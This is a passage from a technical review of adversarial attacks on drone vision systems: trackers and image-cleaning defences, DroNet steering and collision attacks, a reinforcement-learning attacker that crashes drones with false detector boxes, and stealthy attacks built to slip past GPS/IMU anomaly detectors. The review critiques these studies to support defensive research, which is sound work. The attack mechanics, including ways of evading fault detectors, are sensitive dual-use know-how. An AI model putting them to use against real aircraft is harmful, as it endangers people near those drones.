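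Two related teams have run this test on their own cleaners. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, present a small cleaner called AADN. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CMDN*, present one for drones that builds on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. In both cases they joined the cleaner to SiamRPN++ and retrained the cooling-shrinking attack on the combination. The precision scores were:

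| Cleaner and videos | No attack, no cleaner | Attack, no cleaner | Attack, cleaner | Adapted attack, cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADN, OTB100 | 0.905 | 0.471 | 0.777 | 0.573 |
| CMDN, OTB100 | 0.905 | 0.471 | 0.835 | 0.825 |
| AADN, UAV123 | 0.804 | 0.327 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| CMDN, UAV123 | 0.804 | 0.327 | 0.776 | 0.759 |

The adapted attack undid two-thirds of what AADN had restored on OTB100, but only about a ninth on the drone videos of UAV123. CMDN lost very little on either set. When Ad²Attack was also adapted, CMDN's precision on UAV123 fell only from 0.777 to 0.758.

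These results are encouraging for CMDN, but the adapted attacks may have been weak. The adapted IoU attack left CMDN's precision on UAV123 at 0.757, higher than the 0.749 under the original attack. A properly adapted attack should do at least as much damage as the original, because an attacker can always use the original instead. The tests also leave out attacks such as SPARK, which compute a new gradient for each frame and could backpropagate it through the cleaner.

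Jia and colleagues report no adaptive attack, so their figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaner or can't get its weights. That assumption is generous for digital attacks, because someone who can edit the search region inside the drone's software may also be able to copy the cleaner or make the change after the cleaning step. The cleaner is more useful if the attacker can reach only the video link.

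CMDN and AADN are also faster than LRR. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, SiamRPN++ takes 9 milliseconds per frame alone, 15 with AADN, 18 with CMDN and 38 with LRR. CMDN lowers precision by 0.028 on clean UAV123 video. Yu and colleagues also tested CMDN's speed and effectiveness on a drone platform's onboard hardware. The AADN and LRR results come from recorded video.

### Defending transformer and adaptive trackers

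Most of this evidence concerns Siamese trackers. Part of Jia and colleagues' training objective relies on the score maps and box corrections that these trackers produce, and they note that they would have to redesign that part for transformers that predict the corners of the box directly. The doctoral dissertation *Secure and robust UAV tracking systems* (Jia, 2026) proposes a separate defence for transformer trackers that both rebuilds the image and adjusts the search region.

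Cleaning can work on transformer trackers. LRR raised ToMP-50's precision on UAV123 from 0.585 under RTAA to 0.880. The closest test for adaptive trackers used CMDN on Aba-ViTrack, a drone tracker with an adaptive transformer. The IoU attack lowered Aba-ViTrack's precision from 0.864 to 0.805, and CMDN raised it to 0.832, recovering just under half of the loss. The IoU attack doesn't target the mechanism that selects what the tracker computes, and none of these cleaners has been tested against the attack that does.

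Liang and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the gates' decisions, replacing the hard threshold with a gradual one, or training the tracker on attacked images, but they give no results for any of these. A gradual gate would remove the sudden jump, but it would have to blend the features from running a block with those from skipping it. The tracker would then have to run the block every time, losing the computation that the gate was meant to save.

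## DroNet: changing a drone's steering and collision estimates

DroNet outputs a steering value and a collision probability, which a drone running it instead of a tracker converts into a heading and a speed with one line of arithmetic each. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022, first online in 2021), Tian, Wang and colleagues computed image changes that shift these outputs. As far as they knew, nobody had previously studied attacks and defences for drones that rely on deep learning. They measured outputs on stored images and flew no drone, but DroNet's published control rules allow a rough calculation of the resulting commands.

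### One network, two tasks

DroNet is small for an image network, with eight layers and about 320,000 weights. It splits into two branches only at the end. One branch estimates steering as a number on a scale (regression), and the other labels images "collision" or "no collision" (classification). The branches share almost all of the network, so an image change that disturbs the shared layers can change both outputs at once.

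Loquercio and colleagues trained DroNet on data collected on the ground, because flying an unfinished drone in city traffic would endanger people. For steering, they used a public dataset of car footage with recorded steering angles. For collisions, they fixed a camera to a bicycle's handlebars, rode towards vehicles, pedestrians and other obstacles, and labelled about 32,000 images by hand as 0 (far from the obstacle) or 1 (very close). They note that the network's collision "probability" is, strictly speaking, a measure of its confidence.

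No training image had both a steering label and a collision label. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance* that the network therefore learned to follow a lane and to notice obstacles, but not to steer around them. If an attack hides an obstacle from the collision branch, the steering branch is a poor backup for avoiding it.

On test images, DroNet's root-mean-square steering error was 0.109, and its collision output was correct 95.4% of the time. On three outdoor routes, the drone averaged 52, 68 and 245 metres before stopping or colliding, compared with 20 to 28 metres for a drone that only flew straight. DroNet relied mainly on line-like patterns in the image, and it failed in a forest with no visible path.

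### From two numbers to a flight command

For every frame, the control software computes a new speed from the collision probability p and the drone's maximum speed:

new speed = 0.3 × previous speed + 0.7 × (1 − p) × maximum speed.

With p at 0, the drone flies at full speed. With p at 1, it soon stops. The steering value s, between −1 and 1, sets the heading in a similar way:

new heading = 0.5 × previous heading + 0.5 × 90° × s.

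Both rules are low-pass filters, which smooth out brief jumps by mixing each new value with the previous one. Loquercio and colleagues chose the weights by trial to balance smooth flight with quick reactions.

The network ran on a laptop in those flights. The drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, sent 30 frames per second over Wi-Fi to the laptop, which processed about 20 of them and produced the velocity commands. Tian and colleagues assume an attacker who alters the images on this link and knows the network's weights, which Loquercio and colleagues have published. The attack is therefore digital and white-box. The attacker could perhaps have changed the flight commands instead, since these presumably travelled back over the same link, but an operator would be less likely to notice altered images.

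Later versions don't need the video link. *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) and *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) describe DroNet running on a processor aboard a palm-sized drone. A 2026 paper by Niculescu and colleagues describes a second version, which is older than that date suggests. It runs on a 27-gram drone that uses Wi-Fi only for debugging and demonstration video, so an attacker who altered that video would not affect the flight.

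Researchers were still building on DroNet in 2026. According to the survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), the smallest networks in the DroNet family need only about a million multiplications per frame, compared with 41 million for the version by Niculescu and colleagues, but may perform worse in unfamiliar places. *NanoCockpit* (2026) uses a related network with separate collision probabilities for the left, centre and right. *CoDrone* (2025) keeps DroNet's two outputs but describes the collision estimate alone as insufficient for setting a safe speed.

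### The fast attack

The detailed figures below come from Marcello (2025), a university seminar presentation that summarises the study by Tian and colleagues and shares its title.

Most earlier attacks aimed at classifiers, where success simply means a wrong label. A steering value has no such clear line between right and wrong. Deng, Zheng and colleagues, in *An analysis of adversarial attacks and defenses on autonomous driving models*, had raised this problem for cars. Tian and colleagues measure how far the two outputs move together:

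output change = √(steering change² + collision change²).

If an attack shifts the steering value by 0.20 and the collision probability by 0.15, the output change is 0.25.

The fast attack computes how strongly each pixel affects the steering and collision estimates. It adds the two effects, ignoring their signs, and selects the pixels with the largest totals. It then changes the brightness of every selected pixel by the same small amount. Whether it brightens or darkens a pixel depends on the sum of the two effects with their signs included.

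Suppose brightening pixel A raises the steering value by 4 units and the collision probability by 1, while brightening pixel B lowers steering by 3 and raises the collision probability by 2. Without their signs, the changes add up to 5 for each pixel, so the attack selects both. With their signs, they add up to +5 for A and −1 for B, so the attack brightens A and darkens B. Together, the two pixel changes raise steering by 7 units and lower the collision probability by 1.

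The change in DroNet's output grew sharply even when the attack altered only a small share of the pixels. Some barely visible changes moved the collision probability from 0 to 1. In the example images, the attack changed a quarter of the pixels by 0.005 each, about one brightness step out of 255.

For small changes, this rule always raises the sum of the steering value and the collision probability. It can therefore cause false alarms or push the steering towards the positive side, but it lowers the collision probability only when the steering value rises by more than the probability falls, as in the example. Hiding an obstacle without changing the steering would go against the rule, because the sum would fall.

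### The optimising attack

The second attack looks for the smallest image change that moves the output by at least a chosen amount, the threshold τ. With F for the network's pair of outputs, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, the attacker wants to

minimise the size of x′ − x, while the size of F(x′) − F(x) is at least τ.

Tian and colleagues turn this into a single quantity to minimise, the size of the image change plus a penalty for any shortfall below the threshold. They try ten weights for the penalty, with up to 1,000 small steps for each, and keep the smallest change that works. In the results below, the second column translates each threshold into the heading error that would follow if steering accounted for the whole output change and the error lasted:

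| Threshold τ | Heading error, if all in steering | Success rate | Average image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 22.5° | 99.93% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 98.45% | 16.3% |
| 0.75 | 67.5° | 93.66% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 90° | 89.15% | 24.9% |

The perfect score at 0.1 is the least worrying result, because DroNet's steering is typically off by that much without any attack. The last row matters more, because an output change of 1.0 is enough to turn a certain "no collision" into a certain "collision" or the reverse, and the attack caused a change that large on almost nine images in ten.

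The last column gives the size of the image change relative to the image itself, and the changes are surprisingly large. In an image of medium brightness, a change of 24.9% alters a typical pixel by about 32 of the 255 brightness steps, and one of 10.9% by about 14. The attack on AVTrack by Liang and colleagues never altered a pixel by more than about 6 steps. The abstract of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* calls the images from both attacks imperceptible, which is plausible for the one-step changes of the fast attack but doubtful for the larger changes in this table. A few heavily altered images may have raised the averages, since the optimising attack does not limit the change.

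Marcello's outline of the algorithm suggests another explanation. Each step in the outline reduces only the shortfall and ignores the size of the image change, so a smaller change might often have been enough. But the omission may be a mistake in the slides.

### Keeping up with the camera

The fast attack took about 0.105 seconds per image and the optimising attack about 7.42 seconds on a workstation with four Titan X graphics cards. At 30 frames per second, a camera delivers about three new frames during the fast attack and more than 220 during the optimising attack. A drone flying at 2 metres per second travels nearly 15 metres in 7.42 seconds, so its camera shows a different scene by the time the optimising attack finishes.

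At its measured speed, the fast attack isn't quite suitable for real-time use, although Marcello describes it that way. Each change would arrive about three frames late, though it might still have some effect. In the car experiments by Wu and colleagues, a fixed pattern that didn't depend on the current image shifted the steering about a quarter as much as changes computed for each image.

The fast attack could probably run much faster, though. It took 0.105 seconds but needs only about one gradient computation. If the optimising attack used all of its 10,000 steps, each step took less than a thousandth of a second, including the gradient computation, so most of the fast attack's time may have been software overhead. This comparison doesn't hold if Tian and colleagues processed many images at once in the optimising attack. The optimising attack can't be sped up as easily, and its results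 are better read as a measure of how far someone with plenty of time can push DroNet's outputs.

### Two defences

Tian and colleagues tested both defences against the optimising attack. The first, adversarial training, trains the network further on attacked images so that it learns to resist similar changes. The attack's success rate fell only from 99.93% to 97.61% at a threshold of 0.25, and it fell from 89.15% to 81.32% at 1.0.

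Training took 16.52 hours instead of 4.12. Attacking images one at a time takes 7.42 seconds each, so the extra 12.4 hours would have been enough for only about 6,000 images, even if spent on nothing else. The car and bicycle sets together hold about 71,000. A shortage of attacked images could therefore explain part of the weak result, but Marcello notes that the training conditions are unclear.

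The second defence, defensive distillation, trains a new network of the same design to imitate the original. The aim is a network whose outputs change more gradually with the image, which leaves a gradient-based attack less to work with. Tian and colleagues trained the new network to match the original's two outputs and also the activations (intermediate values) in one of its last layers. A weight λ sets how much the activations count. At a threshold of 0.25, the success rates were:

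| Weight λ | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.93% |
| 0.05 | 96.71% |
| 0.1 | 61.24% |
| 0.5 | 73.50% |
| 1.0 | 82.88% |

With λ at 0, the new network imitates only the outputs, and the attack succeeded exactly as often as with no defence. Any benefit therefore comes from matching the activations. The best value of λ stopped the attack on nearly 39% of images and took 8.46 hours of training, about half as long as adversarial training. But halving that value removed almost all of the protection.

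It is also hard to judge robustness from these success rates. The attack can alter the image without limit, so in principle it could replace the image completely and produce any output the attacker chose. When it fails, the search has got stuck, and a harmful change may still exist. Distillation is meant to shrink gradients, which can stall the search without making the network any safer. More search steps, or a change computed on an undefended copy of DroNet, might succeed where this attack failed. A better measure would be how much larger the image change has to be against a defended network, but Marcello gives no figures for this or for the defended networks' accuracy on normal images, which matters on every flight.

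### A change in no chosen direction

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) object that both attacks on DroNet are untargeted, so the attacker cannot control the outcome and might even improve the network's output. Their own attack uses printed patterns.

Marcello's slides call the optimising attack "targeted" and give steering in a particular wrong direction as an example. Hanfeld and colleagues are right on this point, because the threshold sets how far the output must move, but not whether the drone turns left or right, or brakes or speeds up.

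A successful attack can make DroNet's output more accurate, because success depends on how far the output moves from its original value, not from the correct one. For example, if the correct steering value is 0.05 and DroNet outputs 0.30, an attack that moves the output to 0.05 removes the error but still counts as a success at a threshold of 0.25.

A steering change reduces the error only if it goes the right way and the original error was more than half the size of the change. At a threshold of 0.25, the original error would have to exceed 0.125, which isn't unusual for a network with a typical error of 0.109. At 1.0, it would have to exceed 0.5, which should be rare. Reversing a collision estimate that is right 95% of the time will also usually make it wrong. The possibility of accidental improvement is therefore a good reason to discount the results at low thresholds, but not at the highest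 ones.

The lack of control over the direction of the shift is a bigger limitation, especially over several frames. The optimising attack treats each image separately, so it may shift the steering right in one frame and left in the next. Suppose every attacked frame shifts the steering value by 0.25. If the shift is always to the right, the heading command approaches 22.5° to the right. If it alternates between right and left, the filter cancels most of it, and the command swings between 7.5° right and 7.5° left.

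This weakness comes from the attacks' objective. Other attacks can push a steering network in a chosen direction, as Wu and colleagues did with their simulated car. According to NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, its researcher Naman Patel and colleagues steered a car along chosen paths using a digital billboard whose picture adapts to the car's position. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a pattern on another vehicle kept a car's steering off course while the car responded to its changing view.

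Even a clearly wrong output can have an unexpected effect once the vehicle is moving. In closed-loop tests, *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving systems that combine vision with language-based reasoning. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on the target. But when a car was already on an unstable path, the attack sometimes hid one failure while causing or shifting another. Tian and colleagues' open-loop tests can't measure such effects.

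### What the wrong numbers would do to a flight

The example below applies DroNet's published speed rule to three kinds of collision error. It is only an illustration, since Tian and colleagues measured neither commands nor flights. The drone has a maximum speed of 2 metres per second and processes 20 frames per second, so at full speed it flies 10 centimetres per frame. A false alarm raises the collision probability from 0 to 1 on a clear path. A missed obstacle lowers it from 1 to 0 when something is in the way. These are the commanded speeds in metres per second:

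| Frame | One false alarm | Run of false alarms | Run of missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

One false alarm cuts the speed command sharply, but the command is back above 90% of full speed two frames later. The drone loses a total of 10 centimetres of progress. A real aircraft can't change speed that quickly, so it would barely slow down.

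A run of false alarms brings the drone almost to a halt within three frames and keeps it there until the attack ends. This could ruin a delivery or an inspection. Stopping is usually safe in open air, but it may not be close to a wall. In a test without an attacker, Niculescu and colleagues placed a fixed obstacle in a narrow cardboard tunnel. Their drone stopped near the obstacle, slowly drifted towards it and crashed. The drone failed in all six attempts.

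The run of missed obstacles is the dangerous one, although it does not visibly change the commands. The drone keeps flying at full speed and reaches an obstacle a metre away after ten frames, or half a second. If the collision estimate had been correct, the commanded speed would have fallen as it does in the run of false alarms. The filter does not prevent this, because it removes only brief errors.

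Small errors of the same size can also affect flight differently. On a clear path, raising the collision probability from 0 to 0.25 slows the drone from 2 to 1.5 metres per second. In front of an obstacle, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 makes the drone settle at 0.5 metres per second instead of stopping, and it covers the last metre in about two seconds. Both are output changes of 0.25, so a success rate that combines them doesn't show how often the attack would have caused a crash.

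The drone's flight depends on its control rule as well as its network. Niculescu and colleagues found that their network's collision probability sometimes jumped between more than 0.8 and less than 0.3 in front of a real obstacle. They therefore added a running total that grows while the probability is above 0.3 and shrinks while it is below. The total can't exceed 3, and the software adds a fifth of it to each new probability. The software also squares the factor that reduces the speed, so the drone brakes harder.

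This helps if an attack starts after the drone has detected an obstacle. If the total is at its limit when the attack forces the collision probability to 0, the total falls by 0.3 per frame and takes ten frames to reach zero. The drone stays slower than normal during that time. If the attack hides the obstacle from the start, the total never builds up and provides no protection.

The same change makes weak false alarms more effective. A constant false reading of 0.4 would slow the original DroNet drone to 60% of its maximum speed. Under the newer rule, the total grows by 0.1 per frame and reaches its limit after 30 frames, which adds 0.6 to the reading and brings the drone to a stop. This takes a little over two seconds at this version's 12.8 frames per second.

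Niculescu and colleagues also measured how much room the drone needs to brake. They flew it straight ahead and moved a cardboard sheet into its path 1.5 metres in front of it. At 12.8 frames per second, the fastest speed from which it could stop in time was 1.65 metres per second, with about 25 centimetres to spare. At 8.7 frames per second, the limit was 1.41 metres per second. At the higher speed and frame rate, the drone flies 13 centimetres per frame, so hiding the sheet for the first two frames would use up the margin.

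## An attacker that learns when to alter the video

The attacks on trackers and on DroNet aim to change a network's output, without accounting for the effect on the flight. In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) instead trained an attacker with rewards based on the vehicle's motion, for example when the vehicle strays from its target or crashes. They tested this digital attack closed-loop, in simulators and on a small real drone.

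### A false box for the drone to follow

The vehicles in the study run the object detector YOLOv5, which looks for every object of a known kind in each frame. In the drone tasks, the guidance software follows whichever box of the target's class has the highest confidence. Unlike a Siamese tracker, a detector doesn't depend on its own previous output, so one altered frame can erase the real box and create a false one elsewhere.

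*Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2021) describes an earlier version of the work, in which the box's offset from the centre of the frame sets the drone's sideways and vertical speed. A false box left of centre therefore moves the drone left, and a small one moves it forward because the target appears distant.

A network called the generator computes the image change in a single pass from the current frame and the position and size of the desired false box. In the 2021 version, this took 7 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, while ten steps of ordinary per-frame optimisation took 308. The control loop ran ten times a second, so a change computed by optimisation would have arrived about three frames late.

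### Learning from the vehicle's motion

A drone has inertia, so its path depends on its current speed as well as the latest command. Suppose a false box makes a hovering drone accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared for half a second. By the end of the attack, it has moved 12.5 centimetres and is travelling at 0.5 metres per second. If the guidance software brakes equally hard, the drone covers another 12.5 centimetres before it stops. It would hit a wall 20 centimetres from its starting point after the video had returned to normal, though the same push would do no harm in open space.

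A single frame doesn't show how fast the drone is moving, so Yoon and colleagues added a network that keeps a running summary of the frames. They trained it to predict the next frame, which it can't do well without some information about motion.

Reinforcement learning then chooses the false box. In this method, a program tries out actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that lead to high totals. It estimates the value of each action as

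value = reward now + γ × value of the next action,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In one task, the reward at each step is the drone's speed, and the flight ends if the drone almost stops. Take γ as 0.9 and compare two false boxes. One gives a speed of 1 metre per second now and then stops the drone, for a total of 1. The other gives 0.5 now and 1 in each of the next two steps, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.21. An attacker that judged each step separately would choose the first box, but reinforcement learning favours the second.

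### Deciding when to attack

The rule that decides when to alter a frame is separate, and it doesn't use the reward. Two further networks predict the generator's error, a measure of how badly it will fail to produce the desired box. One prediction is for the box that reinforcement learning has chosen, and the other is an average over possible boxes. The attacker alters the frame if

predicted error for the chosen box < predicted average error.

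The attacker alters the frame when its predictions are 0.4 and 0.6, and leaves it unchanged when they are 0.7 and 0.6. It draws both predictions at random from a range that reflects their uncertainty, so it may choose either action when they are close.

The rule alters frames only when the generator is likely to succeed, which may not be when a push would do the most damage. It is meant to make the attack harder to notice by altering fewer frames. Yoon and colleagues had first tried Neural Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain rewards, but it tended to attack when the generator's error was high. They explain that the error is the same whether or not the attacker uses the altered frame, so the method can't learn from it which choice is better.

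The new rule worked as intended in only two of the four simulated tasks, and its effect there was weak. It should cause more attacks when the generator's error is low, which would give a negative correlation between attacking and error. The correlation was −0.06 and −0.11 in the two drone tasks, but +0.26 and +0.24 in the two car tasks. The paper's pseudocode also reverses the rule, attacking when the chosen box has the higher predicted error. This may be a mistake only in the write-up, but the correlations don't rule out a mistake in the program.

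### Crashes in four simulated tasks

In the first task, a drone flies towards a car at an intersection and normally stops about 15 metres away. The episode ends when the drone collides, almost stops or gets more than 40 metres away, and the attacker's final reward is the drone's distance from the car in metres at that point. The second task has a busier intersection, and the final reward is how far left the drone ends up. In the third, a car follows another car, and a collision earns the attacker 10 points plus the car's speed. In the fourth, the car follows another through traffic. Falling more than 50 metres behind earns 10 points and a collision earns 20, again plus the car's speed.

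Yoon and colleagues compared five attacks. One optimises the image anew each time. Two use the generator on every frame, without and with the running summary of earlier frames ("memory" in the tables). The last two add Thompson sampling or the new rule to decide when to attack. The collision rate is the percentage of episodes in which the vehicle hit something:

| Task | No attack | Per-frame optimisation | Every frame, no memory | Every frame, memory | Thompson timing | New timing rule |
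|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, one car | 0 | 0 | 74 | 76 | 0 | 52 |
| Drone, busy intersection | 0 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 8 | 20 |
| Car following a car | 0 | 30 | 66 | 74 | 52 | 76 |
| Car in traffic | 6 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The average final rewards were:

| Task | No attack | Per-frame optimisation | Every frame, no memory | Every frame, memory | Thompson timing | New timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
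| Drone, one car | 15.7 | 15.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 27.8 |
| Drone, busy intersection | 1.8 | −0.4 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Car following a car | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Car in traffic | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 9.3 |

Unlike precision or IoU, a collision rate measures what happened to the vehicle, but it misses other kinds of harm. In traffic, the every-frame attack with memory caused fewer collisions than normal driving, yet its final reward was high because the car usually lost the vehicle it was following. In the third task, the final reward is roughly ten times the share of episodes that ended in a collision, so it adds almost no information.

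Under the every-frame attack with memory, the first drone collided in 76% of flights and ended 29.7 metres from the car on average. Because episodes stop at about 40 metres, at most about a quarter of the flights can have ended at the car, so most of the crashes were into something else. The average reward per step, which in this task is the drone's speed, rose from 1.29 without an attack to 2.16 with the new timing rule.

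All these figures come from the last ten of 200 training episodes in each of five runs per method. Each method was therefore measured over 50 episodes, so the difference between 74% and 76% is one crash. The attackers were still training during those episodes, in the same simulated places where they had practised.

### What the comparisons leave open

Per-frame optimisation did poorly mostly because it was slow. It produced a new image change only about once a second, and someone had to mark by hand where the false box should go. In the first three tasks, Yoon and colleagues allowed it image changes sixteen times as strong as the generator's, and it still caused no drone crashes. In the traffic task, they gave it the same limit as the generator, and the measured difference from the original image rounded to zero. With a limit more than four times as high, it did as well as their own methods.

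None of the comparisons removes the motion reward while keeping the fast generator, so the tables can't show how much training on motion contributed. The best evidence that it did contribute comes from a variation of the second task, in which Yoon and colleagues reversed the reward and the drone ended up on the right instead of the left.

The benefit of timing is even less clear. The new rule altered 55%, 43%, 73% and 50% of frames in the four tasks. It caused fewer crashes than the every-frame attack with memory in both drone tasks, and at the busy intersection it barely moved the drone left on average. The average image difference fell by about half in the first task, but probably only because unaltered frames count as zero. Dividing by the share of frames altered gives 0.165 per altered frame, close to the every-frame attack's 0.174.

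A rule with useless predictions would also attack about half the time. Comparing the new rule with random switching at the same rate would show whether its choice of moments matters, but the study doesn't include this test. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) makes a similar comparison for an attacker that jams a simulated quadrotor. All the attackers made the quadrotor fail every time. On the paper's measure of jamming before failure, the learned attacker scored 0.47 to 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for jamming at regular intervals. This supports learned timing in general, but not this rule for images.

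### The Tello crash

Yoon and colleagues also attacked a real drone, a miniature DJI Tello following a bottle in an office. The Tello used its own sensors to hold the commanded velocity, and a desktop computer connected over Wi-Fi processed the images. The attacker aimed to crash the drone by creating false boxes. The attacker trained during the flight, and the Tello crashed after ten minutes.

This one demonstration is evidence that an attacker can alter live video fast enough to influence a real aircraft through its guidance software, but it can't provide a collision rate. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, how the drone moved before the crash, or how often it crashed in the same room without an attack. Reinforcement learning also usually begins with largely random actions, and a drone that follows random boxes around an office for ten minutes may well hit something even if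 the attacker has learned nothing. Repeated flights with a trained attacker, with random false boxes and with no attack would show how much the training, the false boxes and ordinary flight each contribute to crashes.

Yoon and colleagues assume that malicious software sits between the camera and the detector and can change every frame. For the Tello, that software could run on the desktop, while a drone with its detector on board would need it on the aircraft. The attacker also needs a detector to train the generator on. Yoon and colleagues used YOLOv5, the same detector they attacked, which anyone can download. They didn't test whether the attack transfers to a different detector.

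The attacker needs only the video once it is trained, but during training it also needs data on the vehicle's speed, position and collisions to compute the reward, and it has to crash the vehicle many times. A simulator makes this easy, but the study doesn't test whether an attacker trained in a simulator can crash a real drone.

Yoon and colleagues tested no defence and no human override. The closest thing to a defence was the Kalman filter in the third task, an ordinary smoothing method that combines each new box with a prediction from earlier ones. Even with the filter, the car crashed in 76% of episodes under the timed attack. A pilot watching the Tello itself might have taken over before it crashed, but one relying on the altered video might not have noticed the attack in time.

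### Later attacks with a human at the controls

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest later result on a drone's camera-based control. A person, rather than a learned rule, decides when and how to alter the video. The drone is steered by a diffusion policy, a network that uses the camera image to refine random numbers into the drone's next few waypoints. The attackers computed four patterns in advance, one for each direction of travel. An operator then watched the drone and pressed a key to insert the matching pattern into the video. Four researchers made ten attempts each with a simulated delivery drone, and all 40 ended at the attacker's chosen target. They also succeeded in all 40 attempts with a real ground robot.

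In a simpler simulated task, the operator's feedback kept sideways errors small by switching between patterns, while holding one pattern constantly let them build up. The attack needs the network's weights and access to the video, and its patterns are visible, each covering a quarter of the image. Yin and colleagues tested no defence and flew their drone only in simulation, whereas *FlyTrap* (2025) reports closed-loop tests of a printed pattern on a real drone.

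Reinforcement learning can also train an attacker to redirect a drone without using the camera. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim trained an attacker that biases a motion sensor and observes how the drone responds. It steered drones into a chosen region with a 10-metre radius in 85.1% of attempts, and Han and Kim also redirected a real drone. They call this an upper bound because they assumed that the attacker could already bias the sensor and observe the drone's movements.

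## Whether an onboard fault detector notices the attack

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, object that neither Ad²Attack nor the attacks on DroNet were designed to stay hidden. When a false image pushes a drone off course, its GPS receiver and motion sensors still measure its real movement, which no longer matches the image. Khazraei and colleagues therefore falsified the images and the sensor readings together, and tested this digital attack in a closed-loop simulation with two anomaly detectors running.

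### Predicted and measured readings

A drone's inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures its rotation and acceleration. The flight software combines the IMU readings with GPS positions in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next readings from its last estimate of the drone's position, speed and tilt, and from the commands sent to the rotors. The difference between a measured and a predicted reading is called the residual. It is rarely zero, even in normal flight, because sensors are noisy and wind moves the aircraft.

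The first of the two detectors, the chi-squared detector, is statistical. It squares each residual, divides the square by that residual's normal variance, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, if the residual of a single GPS coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a residual of 0.5 metres scores 1 and one of 1.5 metres scores 9. With a threshold of about 6.6, which corresponds to a residual of 1.3 metres, normal noise causes an alarm in 1% of checks. A lower threshold would catch smaller errors but cause more false alarms.

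The second detector is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network designed for sequences of readings. Khazraei and colleagues set both detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is high for a real aircraft. At 50 checks per second, it would mean a false alarm every two seconds, so an operator would need a stricter threshold or a rule that ignores isolated alarms.

### What counts as hidden, and as effective

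Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector raises the alarm more often under attack than in normal flight. Attackers may not be able to achieve this, so there is also a looser version. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε.

With ε at 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector may catch the attack more than 3% of the time.

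*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses a proof to cover all possible detectors, since nobody can test every one. The proof starts from the standard statistical result that the best detector compares how probable the readings are with and without an attack. Its advantage over guessing therefore depends on how much the two probability distributions differ. If their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of that difference, is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), the attack is ε-stealthy. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.01.

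The definition of success is less careful. An attack is α-effective if the target is at least α metres from the camera at some point. Taken literally, the definition counts the drone's height, so a drone hovering normally 5 metres above its target would already satisfy it for α = 3. The results use a more sensible measure, the drone's deviation from its normal path or from the landing spot.

### Why the deviation has to start small

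The simulated drone follows or lands on a ground vehicle that carries an ArUco marker, a printed black-and-white square that conventional vision software can recognise. The software calculates the vehicle's position relative to the drone from the marker's location and size in the image.

The attacker feeds the flight software false GPS readings, IMU readings and images, all matching what an imaginary drone would measure. The imaginary drone's position, speed and tilt differ from the real drone's by a gap that Khazraei and colleagues write as s. The flight software keeps the imaginary drone above the vehicle, while the real drone flies offset from the imaginary one by s.

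At the moment the attack begins, the readings jump by the size of the initial gap. If the jump is small compared with the sensor noise, a detector can hardly tell it from a normal fluctuation. After that, the gap may change only as the laws of motion allow. If the false position leapt a metre between two readings, or the imaginary drone slid sideways without tilting, the residual would be large. The attacker therefore calculates

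next gap = predicted state of the real drone − predicted state of the imaginary drone,

using the same rotor commands for both. Each false reading then agrees with the prediction made from the one before, apart from ordinary noise and the attacker's own estimation errors. The main trace is the initial jump and the brief correction that follows it.

A small error in tilt grows into a large error in position on its own. Khazraei and colleagues started with only a 0.01 gap in the roll angle, which is about 0.6° if the unit is radians. A drone tilted by that much accelerates sideways at roughly 0.1 metres per second squared. Without air resistance, the position error would be 5 centimetres after one second, 1.2 metres after five and 3 metres after about eight.

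The 2022 theory also implies that a controller that corrects errors quickly makes the attack easier to hide, because the imaginary drone soon settles into normal-looking flight. It further implies that the attack does its damage sooner on an aircraft that drifts away quickly without correction.

### Simulated flights

Khazraei and colleagues used PX4, a common open-source autopilot, in the Gazebo robot simulator. They made the false images by pasting the vehicle and its marker onto a similar background at the calculated position and size.

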